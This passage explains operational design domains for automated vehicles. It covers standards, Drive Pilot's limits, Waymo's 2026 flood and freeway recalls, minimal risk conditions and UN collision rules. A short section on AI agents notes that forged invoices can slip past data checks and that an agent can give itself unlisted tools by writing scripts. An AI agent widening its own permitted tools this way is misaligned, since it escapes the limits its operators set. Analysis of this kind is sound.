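Restrictive mode is safer when someone forgets an entry, but it may also keep the car off roads it could handle. Neither mode helps with a hazard missing from the checklist itself. No checklist can cover everything that might happen on a road, so ASAM asks only that an ODD be complete relative to its checklist.

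Details can also get lost when people rewrite an ODD in another form. Khastgir includes the ODD for a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park both as a table and in prose. The table allows snow and standing water in "small depths only" but doesn't define "small". The prose version allows both without mentioning depth.

### Where the system will work and what it meets today

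An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, so it doesn't change with the weather. ISO has separate terms for real-world conditions. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the system will be used, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

Suppose the carmaker sells its motorway feature in Bavaria. The target domain includes snow, because it snows there in winter, but the ODD excludes it. On a dry January morning, the current domain is within the ODD and the car can drive itself. An hour later it starts to snow and the car has to hand over control, although neither the ODD nor the target domain has changed.

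ISO is inconsistent about how the target domain and the ODD should relate. It says that the target domain often contains more than the ODD, but also that an ODD should generally cover the whole target domain. Full coverage makes sense as a requirement from a buyer, such as a city council ordering a shuttle service, and partial coverage as a description of what the council usually gets. Where the ODD falls short, the standard calls for measures to reduce the risk, including a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

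### Measuring conditions on the move

A vehicle has to compare current conditions with the permitted ones to determine whether it is still inside its ODD. Some comparisons are easy, because a car measures its own speed and can look up the road type on a map. Rain is harder to assess. Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, uses a wetness sensor in the wheel well alongside lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a camera in the rear window. It also has microphones to detect emergency vehicles, and a detailed digital map that is updated over a data connection with accidents and roadworks.

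The words in a public description may not match anything the vehicle measures. AVSC explains that "moderate rain" can stand for how much the rain blocks the sensors, and that the system may not track rainfall. The label gives passengers a reasonable idea of when the service will run, but after a crash, investigators would need the limits the software applied to judge whether the vehicle should have stopped.

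A vehicle also needs to act before conditions reach the limit it is built for. If the driver of the motorway car gets ten seconds to take over, the car will travel another 278 metres at 100 km/h. Suppose a shower is strengthening by 0.2 millimetres an hour every second, and the car's estimate of the rain could be 1 millimetre an hour too low. To hand over before the rain passes 7.6 millimetres an hour, the car would have to alert the driver when its estimate reaches 4.6. Many showers that trigger the alert will never reach the limit, so a wide margin causes many unnecessary handovers.

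In its 2022 draft, ISO asks for enough warning of an approaching boundary, without fixing a number of seconds, for the vehicle to prompt the person to take over, switch to a mode with lower performance or bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The draft also lets manufacturers include a time limit in a boundary, for instance by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that a brief burst doesn't end the trip. The car can then leave its ODD when the two minutes run out, even though the rain hasn't changed.

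According to ISO, tests should include driving inside the operational design domain (ODD), crossing its boundary, and trying to switch the system on outside it, where it should not activate.

### The entries for Drive Pilot

Drive Pilot's ODD has varied by country and over time. Mercedes-Benz first offered the system in Germany on 13,191 kilometres of approved motorway, at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic. The company later won approval there for 95 km/h and aims to reach the legal maximum of 130 km/h by the end of the decade.

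California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Drive Pilot only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour. The permit excludes city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any weather "determined to impact performance" of the system.

That last entry sensibly covers conditions nobody thought to list, but it is circular because it effectively limits the system to weather in which the system works. A driver can't use it to plan a trip, and a tester can't use it to decide whether a particular storm was inside the ODD. The other weather entries name recognisable conditions, though the department's announcement gives no figures for "heavy".

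In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) consider the full ISO description too detailed for comparing systems and propose a one-line code. For example, `US | * | H+ | NR | v3 | none` describes a system for American highways, including construction sites, with any kind of traffic, by day or night, on dry or wet roads and below 60 km/h.

The code is easy to read but coarse. California's limit of 40 miles an hour is about 64 km/h, which puts Drive Pilot just into the next speed band, for systems that drive at up to 130 km/h. The letter for wet conditions also doesn't distinguish a system that stops in heavy rain from one that keeps driving. Someone could note these limits in the last field, which is for additional requirements, but the line would then be less simple.

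### Conditions beyond human ability

None of these entries covers how well a person would cope. Khastgir says the human driver is not part of the ODD, though a driver should know the ODD's limits. This makes an ODD better than SAE's Level 5 for describing what a machine can do beyond human ability.

If a car's radar reliably detects obstacles 150 metres away in thick fog, its engineers could permit it to drive at 80 km/h when visibility is only 30 metres. A human driver could not do this safely, because the car would need about 46 metres to stop, even on a dry road with the brakes and half-second reaction of the earlier example. The engineers would write this condition in the ODD like any other, and they would need evidence about the radar, the brakes and the crash rate.

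The units are less neutral than the format, however, because some are based on human vision. Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see through it, and notes that "visibility" applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths as human eyes. A car that relies on radar would need another measure, such as how much the fog weakens its signal. AVSC similarly notes that lane markings that look faded to a person may still be clear to a vehicle's sensors, or the reverse.

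The ISO standard also defines Level 5 without reference to a human driver. It describes a Level 5 system's ODD as unlimited, meaning that "operation is possible everywhere". Taken literally, this would require a car to drive through deep floodwater. SAE International doesn't require a car to handle conditions that a typical driver couldn't manage.

### What engineers find difficult

In their 2019 paper *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik give long checklists that cover weather, terrain, local traffic rules, the customs of other road users and the availability of map data. They argue that testing only the operational design domain (ODD) isn't enough, because a vehicle also has to respond to objects and events, carry out manoeuvres and deal with its own faults. Any of these can go wrong even when each condition is harmless on its own.

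In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) asked 13 people in the industry how they define an ODD in practice. Seven worked for suppliers, four for carmakers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. All accepted SAE's definition and said there was no standard format for applying it. One described starting with a use for the system and deriving the ODD from it. Another started with a draft ODD, worked out which uses fitted it and then went back and forth between the two.

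The interviewees also reported that colleagues often failed to write down their assumptions, and that the people who developed individual functions had too little say. This is a particular problem for machine learning, because developers need to know the conditions to collect the right training data. If a carmaker assumes that its supplier has included tunnels and the supplier assumes that nobody needs them, the camera software's training data may contain no tunnels. The sample was small and centred on suppliers. The interviews also took place before ISO published its standard, so some complaints about format may be out of date, but a common format doesn't make anyone record their assumptions.

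Most of the interviewees wanted ODDs to also describe a zone just outside the boundary where the system performs less well but is still safe. Engineers could do this and still follow ASAM's rule that every situation is either in or out by drawing two sharp boundaries, one for normal driving and a wider one for reduced performance. For example, the motorway car might slow to 60 km/h in rain between 7.6 and 12 millimetres an hour while the driver prepares to take over.

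Researchers are still trying to clarify the terms. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes many misunderstandings to ambiguous definitions and proposes formal definitions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes a way to link each test to the conditions it covers, so that engineers can trace the link throughout development.

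### Aircraft and AI agents

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the ODD for machine learning in aircraft. Its guidance separates the conditions for the whole system from the ODD of the part trained on data. For a camera system that finds the runway, the ODD might cover distance, height, approach angle and light. EASA wants developers to give the limits of each range, describe how values are distributed within it, and record where one range depends on another. The distribution matters because a system trained on 10,000 daytime approaches and five at dusk is much less likely to be reliable at dusk, even though its training data covers both.

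AI agents based on language models seem to have no agreed equivalent of ISO 34503. The closest proposal is probably the "autonomy certificate" in Feng and colleagues' 2025 paper on levels of autonomy. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its environment and its technical specification, such as its model and tools. This resembles SAE's rule that a level is incomplete without an ODD, but the paper doesn't include a checklist of conditions.

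A company could still write an ODD for a narrow agent. Here is how one might look for an agent that pays invoices:

| For a car | For the agent | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Tools | Accounting software and email, but no web browser |
| Speed limit | Permissions | Payments up to €500 without approval |
| Weather | Data | Typed invoices in English or German from known suppliers |
| Type of trip | Task class | Match an invoice to an order, then pay it or flag a mismatch |

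Ordinary software can enforce the first two entries by withholding the browser and rejecting a payment of €501, without relying on the agent's judgement. The data entry is harder to enforce, because a forged invoice can look exactly like a real one. Unlike fog, a forged invoice is deliberately made to look as though it belongs inside the ODD.

The task class causes the most trouble when people can ask for anything. A motorway feature has one job, which its engineers know in advance. A general assistant might be asked to "sort out the problem with the Lyon supplier", which could mean resending a document, negotiating a discount or responding to a legal threat. A wheel-well sensor can detect water without any interpretation of the road scene, but software has to interpret a request to decide whether it is inside the ODD, and may misunderstand it in the same way as the agent.

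An agent can also change its own conditions as it works. If it writes a script to read a damaged file, it has given itself a tool that nobody listed. The company could forbid this, but then the agent would fail at jobs where a short script is the obvious solution.

An agent may not be able to tell from a request how hard the task is. "Find the missing €40" could take two minutes, or it could be impossible because someone deleted the only record. The tools, permissions, data and task class would be the same in both cases, so the agent might discover the difference only after an hour of searching. A restrictive ODD would exclude unforeseen requests, but handling them is the main reason to use a general assistant.

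## A robotaxi in floodwater: stopping where no driver could continue

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and drove on. Waymo described the incident to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) adds that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. No one was injured.

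### The recall

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could run. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane where the water might be too deep to cross.

As an interim remedy, Waymo added weather-related controls and changed the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD) but did not improve how they respond to water. The company owns the whole fleet, so it could apply the restrictions to every car on the same day.

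In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Meanwhile, Waymo had stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio for weeks, its longest shutdown anywhere, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Crossing the water and stopping before it

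SAE's J3016 does not require even a Level 5 car to cross a flooded road, so it did not require Waymo's Level 4 robotaxi in San Antonio to do so. The recall report likewise describes the defect as a failure to stop.

The car therefore faced two tasks of different classes. No ordinary car could cross the water, so a robotaxi and a human driver would tie on that task. Comparing them is useful for the second task, noticing the water and stopping before it, because people can do that.

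Human drivers don't always stop for floodwater, however. When parts of San Francisco flooded in November 2026, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars. A typical driver may therefore be too low a standard for this task. A robotaxi company also has a reason to aim higher, since a mistake in shared software can affect thousands of cars rather than one.

Waymo's recall report doesn't explain why the car drove on after detecting the water, and the field for the cause is blank. The software may have underestimated the depth or treated a sudden stop in a 40 mph lane as the greater danger. Higher speed leaves less room for error, since a car needs about 49 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 21 metres from 25 mph, assuming the half-second reaction and wet-road braking used in the earlier motorway example.

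Engineers could easily make a car stop for all standing water, but the car would then be useless in the rain. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 patches of water, of which 50 are impassable. If the software stops for 49 of those 50 and for one in twenty of the harmless patches, the cars will make almost 550 stops, about nine in ten of them unnecessary. Engineers can reduce the unnecessary stops by requiring stronger evidence of deep water, but then more cars will drive into floods.

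### Floods after the recall

The interim restrictions failed within a month. On May 20 an unoccupied Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash flood alert, one of the signals Waymo uses to plan its service. Waymo, which had already stopped service in San Antonio, paused rides in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston and said it was still working on software updates for flooded roads. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville.

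AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a longer ordeal in another car that day. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, spent two and a half hours on what is normally a 20-minute commute. Her car tried to pull over for safety, entered a flooded church parking lot and got stuck. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and got out by itself. Finally, it took the right-hand lane under a bridge and got stuck again, while other cars moved more easily through shallower water on the left.

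Only the last of these resembles a task that nearby human drivers were managing to do. They could pass under the bridge by choosing the better lane, so more could be asked of the robotaxi than a safe stop. The parking lot was a different problem. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice, but in a flash flood the car also has to check that its stopping place is dry and likely to stay dry.

Knudsen said that a customer service agent reversed the car out of the water twice. Waymo later told AJC that nobody can drive its cars remotely and that its staff can only suggest manoeuvres. If so, the customer service agent still depended on the car's own driving system to reverse it.

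San Francisco's flood on November 18 produced the opposite error. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the only passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service at around 11 a.m.

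The following Monday, the company suspended Bay Area rides before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) notes that city officials had also asked residents to avoid nonessential travel.

Weather restrictions are sensible while engineers work on the software, but they have two weaknesses. They don't cover floods that nobody forecasts, such as one from a burst water main. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to that and got no answer. The restrictions also rule out many trips that human drivers can make, because most streets in a rainy city remain passable. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that the May pause was right in the short term. In the long term, he said, a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

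### Closed freeway lanes

Two of Waymo's other 2026 recalls concerned closed freeway lanes. Human drivers routinely handle these closures by reading the signs, following the cones and continuing in an open lane or on another road. A human driver is a good standard here, and a car that always stopped safely at the first cone would fall well short of it.

The first of the two recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards.

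The second cause suggests that detecting a closure isn't always enough, just as detecting the water wasn't enough in San Antonio. Waymo addressed both causes with new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company resumed freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

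The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. A day later, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. Waymo then ended freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

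A second recall filed on the same day concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces the recall to a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, about two weeks before filing the recall.

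Waymo's immediate response in both the flood and freeway cases was to narrow the ODD. The freeway restriction removed trips that ordinary drivers make every day, so it put the service further behind a human driver. Keeping cars off a road under deep water does not widen that gap, but closing a whole city's service because one road might flood does.

### Where a car should stop

Under J3016, a Level 4 or 5 system should reach a minimal risk condition when it can't continue driving, but the standard doesn't specify a single place to stop. Where the car stops may depend on the kind of failure, the ODD and the conditions at the time. It might stop in a traffic lane, on a shoulder or in a parking lot, or it might take an ill passenger to a hospital entrance.

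In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith asks whether a stop in an active traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. He proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state a car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, so faults and weaknesses in the driving system don't lower the expectation.

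He illustrates the difference with three Level 4 cars that all stop in a traffic lane, switch on their hazard lights and call for help.

| What happens | What keeps the car from the shoulder | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | The vehicle | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable | The surroundings | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
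| A collision with a deer knocks out critical sensors | The driving system | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

If the driveshaft breaks or the road is impassable, even a perfectly working driving system could do no better. After the deer strike, the car can still roll to the shoulder, but its driving system can no longer tell whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may be wiser than steering blind, yet Smith classes it as a failure. He doesn't think every such failure deserves blame, because engineers plan for parts to break, but he wants people to recognise each one as a failure.

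A human driver blinded by the deer might stop in the lane too. Smith answers that engineers can give a car spare sensors, but nobody can redesign a human being. He therefore doesn't lower his standard to match human weaknesses, and it can apply in conditions that no driver could handle. In his blizzard example, the road is impassable for both conventional and automated vehicles, which is different from a white-out that a car with radar could drive through.

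The standard still depends on an imaginary system. Suppose thick fog hides the shoulder from a car's cameras, but radar would show that it is clear. If the car has no radar, Smith's reasoning implies that stopping in the lane is a failure, since a poor design doesn't lower the expectation. The same reasoning could make almost any stop a failure if someone can imagine better equipment. Smith describes the expected condition as one reasonable for the vehicle in its surroundings, so someone must still judge how good a driving system it is reasonable to assume.

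Smith's distinction also helps in judging the flood cases. In San Antonio, the expected minimal risk condition was a stop before the water, outside the traffic lane if there was room. The car didn't reach any minimal risk condition, because it drove into the flood and increased the danger. The robotaxi on Oak Street in San Francisco did stop before the water, but in a lane that a bystander described as the shallowest one. If other cars could use that lane, the driving system was what kept the car from continuing, and the stop fell short of what Smith would expect. If water or traffic had boxed the car in, stopping there may have been the best any system could do.

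### When any stop counts

Smith argues that the definition of Level 4 becomes circular without an expected condition. A Level 4 system must always reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If that condition is whatever state the system reaches, it succeeds by definition.

The standard example of a Level 3 feature has long been one that alerts the driver to take over and, if nobody responds, stops the car in its lane. Its engineers didn't give it the ability to move to the shoulder. But if stopping in the lane is the minimal risk condition for a car that can do nothing else, the feature reaches that condition every time and qualifies as Level 4. Any other system that reliably stops somewhere would also qualify, leaving nothing at Level 3.

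Smith would avoid this by requiring the car, at a minimum, to stop outside an active traffic lane unless its surroundings or some part of the vehicle other than its driving system prevents it. This applies at every level, but the human is responsible for meeting the requirement at Level 3 and below, and the system is at Level 4 and above. Under this rule, a manufacturer that leaves out a backup power supply couldn't claim that its car did all it should have when the main supply failed.

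### Where the driving system ends

The proposal needs a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which Smith concedes is hard to draw. His example is a brake actuator, which turns a command into pressure on the brakes. It might belong to the vehicle, because an ordinary car could have the same part, or to the driving system, because the software relies on it to stop. If a similar part in the steering fails and the car can't leave its lane, the classification determines whether stopping there meets the expectation.

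Smith points out that J3016 already relies on a boundary between the vehicle and its driving system. The standard uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for what a vehicle does by itself after a failure, separate from anything the driving system does. The San Antonio recall also separates the two, since it names the driving system as the defective equipment. The boundary made no difference in that case, because the driving system clearly made the decision to continue into the water. The boundary is harder to draw in a vehicle designed for automation from the start, because its brakes, steering, power supply and software are closely integrated and there is no conventional version to compare it with.

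## Which crashes a regulator expects an automated car to avoid

An automated car can usually stop in time for floodwater, but even an excellent one may be unable to avoid a crash when another driver swerves into its lane a few metres ahead. Regulators therefore have to decide which crashes they expect it to avoid. The most detailed rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems, such as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, drive a car on motorways without further input from the driver.

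The regulation, which has 57 parties according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A revision in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes by themselves on the way to an emergency stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists four supplements adopted up to 2025, none of which appears to change the collision rules.

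### Preventable and unpreventable crashes

Regulation 157 prohibits a system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

An annex gives guidance on which crashes count as preventable in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead suddenly brakes. Engineers simulate a "competent and careful human driver" in the same situation. The crash is preventable if the simulated driver avoids it and unpreventable otherwise.

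According to the annex, an automated system may be able to prevent even some of the crashes labelled unpreventable. The label therefore covers both beyond-human tasks, which a faster machine could manage, and impossible tasks, which no car could manage.

### The modelled driver

The annex offers two models of the driver, and engineers can take guidance from either.

| | First model | Second model |
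|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | Repeated checks of distance and speed |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Gentler braking | No | Yes |

In the first model, the driver responds only by braking hard. The driver's reaction time is measured from when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander by up to that much. The driver starts braking 1.15 seconds later, and the brakes take another 0.6 seconds to reach full strength.

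The second driver is more defensive and brakes in proportion to the danger. If a car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower, this driver brakes moderately, at about 4 m/s², when the gap is just under 20 metres, and at the full 6 m/s² when it is under about 16 metres. The two models can lead to different conclusions about whether a crash was preventable.

Regulation 157 also lists crashes that a system must avoid whatever the simulated driver would do. It must stop behind a stationary vehicle, for example, and at up to 60 km/h it must not hit a pedestrian who walks across the road in plain view. For cut-ins, the regulation gives a formula. The system must avoid the crash if

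time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is how much faster the automated car is going than the other car. The formula amounts to a reaction time of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². It applies when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, provided that the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

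### A car cuts in 10 m/s slower

Suppose an automated car is doing 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, when another car cuts in at 20 m/s. To avoid a crash, the automated car has to lose 10 m/s before the gap closes. If its brakes work at full strength immediately, the gap it needs is

closing speed × reaction time + closing speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The first modelled driver needs 10 × 1.15 + 100 ÷ 15.2, or about 18.1 metres. A system that brakes equally hard but reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 9.6 metres.

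| | Reaction time | Braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled driver | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | 18.1 m |
| Regulation's formula | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² | 11.8 m |
| Fast system | 0.3 s | 7.6 m/s² | 9.6 m |

If the gap is between 9.6 and 18.1 metres, the fast system can avoid the crash but the modelled driver can't. The formula seems to require the system to avoid the crash whenever the gap exceeds 11.8 metres, which covers almost three-quarters of that range. Below 6.6 metres, braking alone can't prevent the crash, even with no reaction time.

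However, this makes the formula look stricter than it is. The driver model starts when the other car noticeably drifts from the centre of its lane, but the formula measures the gap later, when the tyre is over the line. In the 0.72 seconds of visible movement before that, the gap shrinks by 7.2 metres if nobody brakes, so a gap of 11.8 metres at the line was 19 metres when the drift began.

A modelled driver who starts reacting at the beginning of those 0.72 seconds needs 18.1 metres, so they would avoid every crash that the formula covers. Allowing 0.6 seconds for the brakes to reach full strength adds almost 3 metres to the driver's distance, which makes the formula about 2 metres stricter than the driver. On this reading, the formula covers none of the crashes that the fast system could avoid and the driver couldn't, or about a quarter of them if the brake delay is included.

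The formula is therefore close to a human standard for a cut-in that is visible for barely long enough to be covered. It doesn't cover sharper swerves, although a machine's quick reactions would help most there. After 0.4 seconds, the first modelled driver has only just finished judging the risk, while the fast system is already braking.

In such cases the broad duty still applies and, read literally, requires a system to avoid any crash it safely can, including those that no human could. But the regulation allows that a system may not fully meet this duty outside the listed conditions, and requires only that it not switch off or unreasonably change its control strategy. The original 2021 text, reproduced by Lexploria, required a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver in conditions the text did not specify. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 revision omits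 that sentence, though the regulation still defines "unreasonable risk" by comparison with a competently and carefully driven car.

### Newer rules for automated cars

Governments have since applied the same human standard to cars that drive themselves on ordinary roads, but with less detail about the driver.

| Rule | Standard of comparison | How to show that a car meets it | Status in December 2026 |
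|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Competent and careful driver | Driver models, fixed conditions and tests | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | At least a competent and careful driver | Manufacturer's safety case, audits and tests | Adopted in June 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers, or higher | Assessment against safety principles | Principles still in draft |
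| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manually driven vehicles in comparable services | Manufacturer's safety criteria and tests | In force since 2022 |

Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes Regulation 185 and a parallel text, GTR No. 26, as the first global framework for driving systems at Levels 3 to 5. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and can't use systems that modify themselves by learning on the road. GlobalAutoRegs notes that Regulation 185 also covers buses and trucks.

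UN News (2026) expected Regulation 185 to take effect about a month after its adoption in June, while the UK government expected early 2027. The later date seems more likely, since Regulation 157 took seven months to take effect. According to the United Nations (2026) notice to governments, a new regulation doesn't take effect for those that object or choose not to apply it.

Regulation 185 leaves more room for interpretation than the lane-keeping rules in Regulation 157. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard. They could use a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or assess the car's behaviour. Two companies could therefore use different tests to meet the same standard.

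The UK has chosen to assess how automated vehicles behave. Its 2024 Act calls for safety principles that aim to make them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, including responding to hazards proactively, adapting to the weather and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design. None specifies a reaction time or a braking rate. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation ran until September 9 and that the final statement will go to Parliament in 2027.

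The department sets "careful and competent" above average, because average driving includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It wants any comparison to use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This is more demanding than the "typically skilled" driver in SAE's Level 5, which refers only to skill. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering an even more specific standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

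The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles compares their risk with that of manually driven vehicles providing similar transport, and gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative limit. This is closer to a statistical standard than the UN or UK rules are, though manufacturers must still show that their systems avoid foreseeable and preventable crashes.

### A driver who never looks away

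Waymo has built its own reference driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON is always sober and watching the danger, which no real driver is all the time. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, so it responds faster to a car that lurches into its path than to one that edges out.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares NIEON with Waymo's software. The study, which first appeared in 2022, started with 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports and other records. The Waymo researchers then simulated what would have happened if their software had replaced one of the original drivers. They left out cases that didn't suit the software's vehicle or operating area.

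In 36 of the simulations, the Waymo car had to respond to someone else's mistake and had a chance to avoid a crash. In 20 of these, it avoided the crash without any emergency manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early. The other 16 required hard braking or swerving, so the researchers ran them again with NIEON making the emergency response.

| In the 16 emergencies | Waymo software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
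| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's software also produced a lower injury risk in each of the six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, mainly because the software reacted earlier. In three of the six, NIEON hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact.

The result covers only the emergency response, because NIEON, a model of an ideally attentive human driver, starts with the speed and position the Waymo car had when that response began. Waymo's lead is also only two crashes out of 16, in simulations the company ran on its own software, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would beat an attentive driver. The simulations do provide two examples of crashes that the software avoided and NIEON did not.

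Scanlon and colleagues criticise fixed reaction times like those in Regulation 157, because people respond at different speeds in different situations. Their alternative is more realistic but harder for an outsider to apply, because someone has to judge when each danger first became visible and when it became obvious. Regulation 157 only requires adding two fixed times, 0.4 and 0.75 seconds.

Waymo also uses NIEON to help decide whether its cars are ready to carry passengers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, divided into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software had to do at least as well as NIEON in each group on both collisions and serious injuries, and it did. Waymo made the comparison stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists,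 the people most at risk, by giving NIEON a faster reaction time.

Waymo doesn't require its software to outperform NIEON in every scenario. One reason is that the simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then gives NIEON the best result. That is an unfair advantage, because a person has to choose one without knowing how the others would turn out.

The scenarios concentrate on crashes near NIEON's limit. Kusano and colleagues see little value in adding many crashes that NIEON could not avoid, because they expect Waymo's software to fail in those too. Yet the Chandler study includes two crashes that the software avoided and NIEON did not. Tests designed this way can show that a system matches a very good driver, but they provide little evidence of how far it can outperform one.

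### The dispute over a human standard

Regulators like the human standard partly because it already exists. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a page about research for the UK government, calls "careful and competent" the legal benchmark for human driving. After a car hits a cyclist, an investigator can ask whether a careful driver would have seen the cyclist, and courts and driving examiners have long made such judgements.

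Under the standard, a crash can also count as unpreventable when the system could have prevented it. In the cut-in example, suppose the gap is 15 metres when both clocks start. The fast system normally reacts in 0.3 seconds and would avoid the crash. This time, a software fault delays it for a second, and it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h. The modelled driver would also have crashed, at about 25 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable even though the system performed worse than it normally does.

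This failure might still violate Regulation 157's broad duty, but a rule that used only the driver model would allow it. Judging each system by its own best performance would create another problem, because a manufacturer with slower sensors would face a lower standard.

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards for automated vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that automated cars could meet even this one.

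The Department for Transport decided against a higher standard for now. It argues that nobody has defined one, that extra national requirements would conflict with the UN rules, and that delay would postpone any safety benefits. Scanlon and colleagues cite research that supports the last point, in which Kalra and Groves found that society would gain more from deploying slightly safer cars early than from waiting for much safer ones.

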